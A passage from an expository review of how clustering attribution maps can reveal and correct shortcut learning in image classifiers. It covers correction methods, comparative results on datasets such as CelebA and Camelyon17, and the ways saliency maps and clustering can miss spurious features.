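Adding the direction at layers 4 and 10 pushed the network towards "melanocytic nevus", as expected for a bandage. Adding it at the input lowered that class's probability to zero, so the direction there cannot represent what the network associates with moles. The projection still repaired most of the damage, because it removes the same direction that the test adds. This kind of recovery is therefore not evidence that the direction represents a bandage.

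Anders and colleagues looked for that evidence in attribution maps of the linear classifier. The high scores lay precisely on the bandages at layer 10, but some fell on the mole at layer 4.

Their last test, on a classifier of men's and women's faces, was less successful. Shirt collars were common among the men in the training data and rare among the women. At layer 10, the projection corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women. It also made the network misclassify 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women it had classified correctly. Since the network had been right on 94% of the faces, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and accuracy fell.

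The maps suggest that this happened partly because the direction included ears as well as collars, since men with collars also tended to have uncovered ears. The direction also came from photographs of men only, and among women it sometimes responded to a pearl necklace or the outline of long hair.

### From a few examples to labels for the whole dataset

A cluster rarely contains every affected image, and many correction methods need to know which images have the feature. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use the concept activation vector to search for the rest. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$ and $v$ the feature's direction, the image's bias score is

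$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = v^\top a(x)$$

The reviewer starts with a few affected images from a cluster. The software uses them to compute a first direction and ranks the remaining images by their scores. The reviewer then checks the highest-ranking images and corrects their labels, and the software recomputes the direction. Each round should improve both the labels and the direction, and the reviewer doesn't have to look through thousands of images that probably lack the feature.

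The same direction can also produce pixel-level labels. If the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activations are $a(x) = (5, 5)$, the two activations contribute 3 and 4 to a bias score of 7. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces these contributions back to the pixels, which gives an attribution map for the feature instead of the class. Applying a threshold to the map gives a mask, for example around a bandage, a ruler or a pacemaker.

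Pahde and colleagues applied their procedure to four medical tasks: detecting melanoma in skin photographs, abnormalities in images of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiogram recordings. They tested two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50) and vision transformers, using both planted and naturally occurring spurious features.

Masking has limits that better software would not remove. A scanner's slight colour shift has no outline to mask, and a ruler may lie across the lesion, so masking the ruler can hide medical evidence. A network may also represent different features in much the same way. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns that indicate a lesion and natural variation in skin tone.

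Sparse autoencoders offer another way to isolate a feature. They translate a layer's activations into a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one concept. A developer could then set the unit for bandages to zero instead of projecting out a direction. As with directions, if the unit also responds to moles, this would remove information about moles too.

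In networks that already predict through named concepts, correction can start from the reviewer's judgments of those concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* converts these judgments into labels for individual images, which then guide the retraining.

### How the methods hold up when data is scarce

Most tests of correction methods use datasets with many examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with far fewer such examples, on ResNet-18 networks that had already learned a shortcut. Three of the methods are retraining the last layer on a balanced subset; Sagawa and colleagues' training, which concentrates on the groups with the highest error; and the projection, this time followed by fine-tuning.

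The fourth method, RR-ClArC, penalises the network for responding to the feature's direction. With $g$ as the part of the network after the chosen layer, it adds to the loss a multiple of

$$\big(\nabla_a\, g(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

which is the square of the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues defined. It resembles the "right for the right reasons" loss, but uses a direction where that loss uses a mask.

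The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. A generator alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If the prediction changes to "smiling" only because the generator made a watermark bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". The altered image then joins the training set, adding an example to a rare group.

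The study used five datasets:

- **Squares** contains artificial images. The label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling** contains CelebA portraits with a watermark whose opacity is the spurious feature.
- **Blond** also comes from CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17** contains tissue images from two hospitals, which differ in colour.
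- **Follicles** contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The spurious feature is their size, and the correlation occurs naturally.

All but the last had two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the feature and 98% of the other lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature, as did only 2% of the other. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The table gives the original network's average accuracy over the four groups, then the change in percentage points with each method. The methods that need group labels received the true ones.

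| Dataset | Original accuracy | Last layer | Sagawa | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
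| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings, but it used information that the other methods lacked. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data. Bender also helped invent CFKD, so the test is not independent. Only the projection and the training method of Sagawa and colleagues raised the average in every setting.

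Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare. In most settings, it had only 32 images, eight per group, and the network usually classified nearly all of them correctly already, leaving little error to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, it came second.

### When the labels come from clusters

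Delzer and Bender then replaced the true labels with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. The next table shows how well these labels identified the rare groups. The last column gives, for each group, the share of assigned images whose label for the spurious feature was correct.

| Dataset | True size of rare groups | Size according to the clusters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
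| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

Clustering worked reliably only for background brightness, the simplest of the features. The researchers could not obtain usable labels for either version of Blond or for asymmetric Smiling, and for symmetric Camelyon17 they obtained them for only one class. On Blond, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the difference between the hospitals. The clusters may have shown real patterns in these cases, but not the ones the researchers had planted.

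Even the successful labels took a lot of manual work. K-means and other automatic algorithms almost never produced usable groups, probably because the clusters differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps as points on a plane and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many settings and network layers. They knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results.

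Using cluster labels instead of true labels weakened the corrections less than these figures might suggest. Over the five settings in the second table, the projection raised average group accuracy by 13.9 points with true labels and 10.7 with cluster labels. The penalty raised it by 15.4 and 12.1 points, and last-layer retraining by 5.9 and 2.0. However, these averages overstate how well clustering works because they leave out the four settings where it failed. The penalty was also inconsistent. On Follicles, it reached 79.8% with true labels but only 68.8% with cluster labels, which is worse than no correction.

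Choosing among the corrected networks was part of the difficulty. When a rare group has only two validation images, one lucky answer raises its accuracy by 50 percentage points. For the penalty method on Follicles, with labels from clusters, the validation score had no meaningful relation to accuracy on the test images. Collecting even a few dozen more images of the rare groups and using them to compare networks might help a developer more than a better correction method would.

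### What a successful correction proves

If accuracy rises on images where the feature and the class vary independently, the correction has made the classifier less dependent on the feature or on something that accompanies it. This supports the diagnosis but does not prove that the reviewer named the cluster correctly. For example, the direction for "shirt collar" also included ears, so a projection that suppressed only the ears might have improved some of the same predictions.

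The improvement may also come from another part of the procedure, such as the retraining that followed Kuhn and colleagues' patch removal or the mere presence of noise in core risk minimisation. Anders and colleagues controlled for this by giving another network the same fine-tuning without the correction. On the coloured digits, they also projected out random directions, which lowered accuracy sharply, so the benefit there depended on removing the right direction.

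An accuracy test can succeed even when the diagnosis is imprecise. For the class "ocarina", a small wind instrument, Anders and colleagues made a network largely insensitive to a direction meant to represent a coloured pattern. But attribution maps showed that the network still relied on parts of the pattern.

A failed correction does not refute the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender had created the correlation in asymmetric Camelyon17 themselves, and the original network classified only 42% of the worst group correctly. CFKD and the penalty left average group accuracy almost unchanged, while the projection raised it by six points. Someone who tried only the first two methods might have wrongly concluded that the hospitals' colours did not matter.

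The developer can test the correction by repeating the original intervention. In the fire-engine example, adding the logo should now change the probability by about 2 points instead of 45, while removing the ladder from a real fire engine should still lower it as much as before. If removing the ladder no longer lowers the probability, the correction has suppressed a core feature along with the shortcut.

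## What can cluster review miss?

An intervention can test only a fault that somebody already suspects, so a shortcut that never appears in a cluster goes untested. The review can miss a shortcut at any step, from computing the attribution maps to interpreting the clusters.

### Maps that follow the picture instead of the network

An attribution map is useless for an audit if it would look the same for any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checking whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

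Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after randomisation, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

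Later work weakened the case for using these tests to choose a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise do very well on the similarity score used to compare maps. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should give the lake low scores both before and after randomisation. In their own tests, which hid parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient methods. Five of these six researchers had also introduced Spectral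 Relevance Analysis, which uses LRP, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

A newer experiment tests whether maps can reveal a shortcut, which is closer to what an audit needs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs, 4,800 of each animal. In the shortcut version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of all photographs had one, and in the last version none did. Networks trained on the shortcut version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 on balanced ones, while networks trained on the balanced version reached 0.89 on both.

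Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution score inside the marked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for photographs with a watermark and about 1 for the same photographs without it, whichever version the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, for networks trained on the shortcut and balanced versions.

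| Method | Whether the test image has a watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector (no network) | 39% | 0% |

The maps showed that a watermark was present but gave little indication of whether it affected the classification. A cluster of watermark maps could form even if the network does not use the watermark to tell cats from dogs.

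The opposite error is worse for an audit, because nothing prompts the reviewer to check. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reversed brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP gave the marked area lower scores than the same area without a mark. A reviewer looking for high scores would probably overlook the shortcut.

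These results don't show that every map is unreliable. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, so their measure cannot separate evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat", and they did not test Grad-CAM. Training also had a small but consistent effect, since every method gave the watermark slightly more weight when the watermark predicted the class. Clustering the horse photographs without the maps had not isolated the source tag, so the tag's cluster reflected more than a conspicuous piece of text.

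*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, uses controls that would also suit cluster review. It compares each attribution map with one that marks small, conspicuous spots without using a classifier, and repeats the comparison with randomised networks. To measure how much a classifier relies on a lesion, it fills the lesion in with surrounding tissue and records the change in score, then subtracts the average change from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere. If filling in the lesion lowers the score by 1.2 and filling in the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the lesion accounts for a drop of 1.0.

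*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

### Features with no place in the image

Some shortcuts, such as an image's overall lightness, have no location for a map to highlight. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of 15,000 animal photographs and lightened half of 15,000 vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these photographs had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on images where lightness was no longer correlated with class.

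Every part of an image has a lightness value, so Clark and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell on lightness instead of hue or saturation. For four of the five methods, this share rose with the brightness of the test image and hardly depended on the training data. For the fifth, deconvolution, the share was higher for altered images only when the network had learned the lightness shortcut, which is what an auditor would want.

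Medical images contain many signals of this kind. Achara and colleagues trained attribute models that identified the recorded sex from chest X-rays with 94% accuracy and the source of skin photographs with 99%. A disease classifier could use the same signals. On tissue and skin images, where such signals may lie in the colour and texture of the whole image, scaling down the suspicious locations did not by itself reliably narrow the accuracy gap between groups. Kuhn and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays, in which the patients' age had often inflated the reported accuracy. Age can affect the bones, heart and lungs, so no single patch is likely to reveal it.

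The best remedy is to lighten, recolour or blur the whole image and see whether the prediction changes. This needs no attribution map, but the auditor must know which properties to test. Clustering can sometimes suggest them, because a change across the whole image may alter the pattern of attribution scores. For example, the clusters that Delzer and Bender outlined by hand separated images by background brightness.

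A shortcut can also depend on something that is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the animals apart. The network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. A reviewer who saw a cluster of such maps would probably judge the cluster core.

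Bacha and George trace the prediction back to the training images instead. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, they compute

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\ \nabla_\theta L(z')\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each gradient lists how the loss on one image would change with each weight. If the lists are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so a small training step that lowers the loss on one image also lowers it on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the maps highlighted the square.

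The maps were checked on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each pair, the network was trained for one step on the training image with only 20% of its pixels kept. Keeping the most influential pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping random pixels raised it by 0.08. The evidence on shortcuts is more limited because it comes from a single planted feature.

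A simpler precaution is to also cluster maps of the training images, where the red square is visible. This would not reveal the network's evidence for "cow", which is the absence of a square and so has no location in any photograph.

### Core and spurious features in the same region

A colour cast from a clinic's camera affects both the lesion and the surrounding skin. If attribution scores are high on the lesion, the reviewer cannot tell from the map whether the classifier is responding to the lesion's own colour or to the cast. Accepting the cluster as valid leaves any reliance on the cast in place, while rejecting it leads to a correction that also hides the lesion.

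Achara and colleagues found such an overlap in their skin photographs, where some shortcut contributions lay on or near the lesions. Covering the shortcut cells from their group maps narrowed the vision transformer's accuracy gap by 3.7 points and raised its accuracy by 0.6 points. Covering the task cells narrowed the gap by 4.0 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The two kinds of cell therefore differed somewhat, but not in the way the method is meant to reveal.

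An accurate network may also have to use a feature that carries no information about the class, which Clark and colleagues call a *suppressor*. Suppose a watermark partly covers the object in an image. One pixel has a brightness of 5, of which 3 comes from the object and 2 from the watermark, and a neighbouring pixel shows only the watermark, with a brightness of 2. The network can recover the object's brightness by subtracting, 5 − 2 = 3. A reviewer would probably judge the watermark spurious, and a correction that stopped the network from using the neighbouring pixel would leave it with 5 instead of 3.

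Changing one property at a time helps, for example by shifting the colour of the whole photograph while keeping the contrast between lesion and skin. Methods that divide a layer's activations into subspaces can also separate two features in the same place, if the network represents them differently. Achara and colleagues' correction subtracts from the shortcut map whatever it shares with the task map. This protects the core feature, but also any shortcut that coincides with it.

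### Rare shortcuts

Clustering shows what is common, which is not always what is dangerous. Suppose that 2% of the images in a class contain a shortcut. A random sample of 50 images, the number per class that Ghorbani and colleagues used for ACE, contains two or more of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{50} - 50 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 1 - 0.36 - 0.37 \approx 0.26$$

In about three audits out of four, the sample therefore has at most one example, too few to form a cluster. A 95% chance of getting at least two takes 236 images. ACE's frequency rules would still discard the cluster, because they depend on the share of photographs, which stays at 2% in a larger sample. The rules are designed this way because ACE is meant to explain what usually identifies a class, whereas an auditor is looking for unusual cues.

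Test accuracy is a poor safeguard against rare shortcuts. If a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images but on only 10% of those where the shortcut misleads it, and the latter make up 2% of the test set, its overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 10\% = 93.3\%$$

At a hospital where half of the images have the misleading feature, accuracy would be 52.5%. Delzer and Bender note that test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so the test set may not show even the small decline. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), which averages attribution scores over named parts of the image, reports a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy.

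To find rare shortcuts, an auditor can oversample errors and unusual images, and show the reviewer the clusters the software would normally discard. Spectral Relevance Analysis uses every image of a class and has no minimum cluster size, which may be why it isolated the small group of aeroplane photographs with blue bands.

### Settings that change the clusters

Cluster review can miss a small group of maps if the number of clusters is too small, even when every image is included. Suppose a single number describes each of 1,000 maps. The 980 ordinary maps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the 20 watermark maps all lie at 12. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the maps and their cluster centres. The table compares the best grouping that gives the watermark maps their own cluster with the best one that does not.

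| Number of clusters | Watermark maps separate | Watermark maps mixed with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,200 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 510 | 475 |
| 6 | 327 | 350 |

With two clusters, k-means reduces its error far more by splitting the ordinary maps than by separating the 20 watermark maps. The watermark maps get their own cluster only when there are six or more clusters. With fewer, a reviewer who opens only the maps nearest each centre will see none of the 20.

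Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) show similar effects within one image in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*. They used k-means to cluster a ResNet-18's activations at each position in a photograph of a car and a person. When they used the three deepest of five layers, the person got a separate cluster if there were ten clusters, but not if there were five. When they included the shallowest layer along with deeper ones, five clusters were enough to separate the person. With the shallowest layer alone, the clusters followed edges and changes in colour. Two runs with the same settings also divided the photograph differently, because k-means starts from random centres.

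The number of clusters can also affect a correction. After the suspicious patches were removed, worst-group accuracy was 56.7% when Kuhn and colleagues used three clusters and 61.0% when they used two, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. An auditor can repeat the clustering with several layers, cluster numbers and starting points, and inspect any cluster that looks suspicious in at least one run. This multiplies the reviewer's work, and some of the extra clusters will be false alarms.

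### One shortcut in place of another

Correcting one shortcut can make another more harmful. Li and colleagues, who reported the carton watermark, call this the whac-a-mole dilemma. They created two test sets to study it: ImageNet-W, which consists of watermarked ImageNet photographs, and UrbanCars. In Chakraborty and colleagues' UrbanCars results, for example, balancing the data for the background alone made the classifier worse on cars with an unusual object beside them.

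This can happen even if the network gives the second shortcut no more weight than before. Suppose a city car adds 1.5 to the score for "city car", a city background or object adds 3, and a country background or object subtracts 3. A city car on a city street with a country object next to it scores 1.5 + 3 − 3 = 1.5, and the classifier gets it right. If a correction removes the influence of the background, which had been masking the object's effect, the score falls to 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 and the classifier gets it wrong.

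Kuhn and colleagues report a similar problem on CelebA. They expected the patches that distinguished the clusters to show gender, but the patches showed the colour of clothing, jewellery and neckties. They take this as a repetition of Li and colleagues' finding, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the patches show how two clusters differ, not what the classifier started relying on after a correction. The classifier also already had a worst-group accuracy above 90%. Neckties and jewellery are among the visible signs of gender in a portrait, so the patches may show parts of the expected feature. Kuhn and colleagues checked the correlations against CelebA's attribute labels, which confirms that the features occur together in the photographs but not that the classifier relies on them.

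After each correction, an auditor has to compute and cluster new maps, because testing the corrected classifier only on the original shortcut would miss a case like the country object.

### Tidy stories about mixed clusters

A reviewer can find a common theme in a cluster that has none. Boubekki and colleagues grouped the activations from all training images of birds into ten clusters. One contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, but also a watermark. They suggest that the network treats these as similar high-level concepts related to birds. Ten clusters may instead have been too few to separate small, conspicuous details. A reviewer who saw mostly heads and tails would name the cluster "bird parts" and judge all of it core, including the watermark.

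Attribution scores would not have resolved the question, because the top-ranked cluster depended on the method. Three methods, including LRP, gave this cluster the highest average score among correctly classified images, but Integrated Gradients and a Grad-CAM variant each ranked a different cluster first.

Expectations can also shape what people see in a map. Ghorbani and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people shown identical explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions. A reviewer who believes that a classifier relies on backgrounds may well see support for this in an ambiguous cluster. A second reviewer can help guard against this by naming the cluster without seeing the first reviewer's note.

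Naming a feature correctly does not determine whether it is spurious or core, because that also depends on the task. Kuhn and colleagues note that Chinese characters may be spurious for recognising objects but core for predicting where a photograph was taken. If a developer adapts a network to a new task, the old verdicts no longer hold, even for features that the network still uses in the same way.

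### What a clean review permits an auditor to say

If no cluster looks suspicious, the auditor can report that the reviewers found no shortcut in these images with this attribution method, layer and number of clusters, but not that the classifier has no shortcuts.

The difference can be large. Suppose that the maps mark a shortcut 80% of the time, that clustering then isolates it 70% of the time, and that the reviewer then recognises it 60% of the time. The chance of finding it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so 66% of classifiers with such a shortcut would get a clean review. If 80% of sound classifiers also get one, and the auditor thought at the start that a shortcut was as likely as not, the probability of a shortcut after a clean review is

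$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.66}{0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.45$$

The review has lowered it only from 50% to 45%. These rates are invented. An auditor would have to estimate the real ones by planting shortcuts in similar classifiers and counting how many the reviewers find.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), an earlier paper by Achara and colleagues, points out that clustering attribution maps provides no statistical test for the whole dataset. It offers permutation tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce an equally strong match between the maps of different models. These tests require the auditor to already suspect an attribute, so they can follow up a cluster review but not replace it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI systems, recommends attribution for triage,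 debugging and initial auditing, but not as the only method when the auditor needs to explain a model's internal computation.

Results from small classifiers may not carry over to large vision-language models. The studies by Kuhn and colleagues and by Koebler and colleagues used such models to write captions or judge clusters, but the audited classifiers were much smaller.

*PhaseWin* (2026) comes closer by testing attribution on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. The method searches for the image regions that best restore a chosen score. The researchers used it to look for evidence of the correct class in photographs that one version of CLIP had misclassified. When they revealed regions in order of importance, the area under the score curve was more than twice as large as with RISE, a method based on random masks. This supports the maps that a cluster audit of CLIP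 would need, but it does not test whether clustering them would expose a shortcut. A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so the auditor must also decide which word or sentence the maps should explain before making them.
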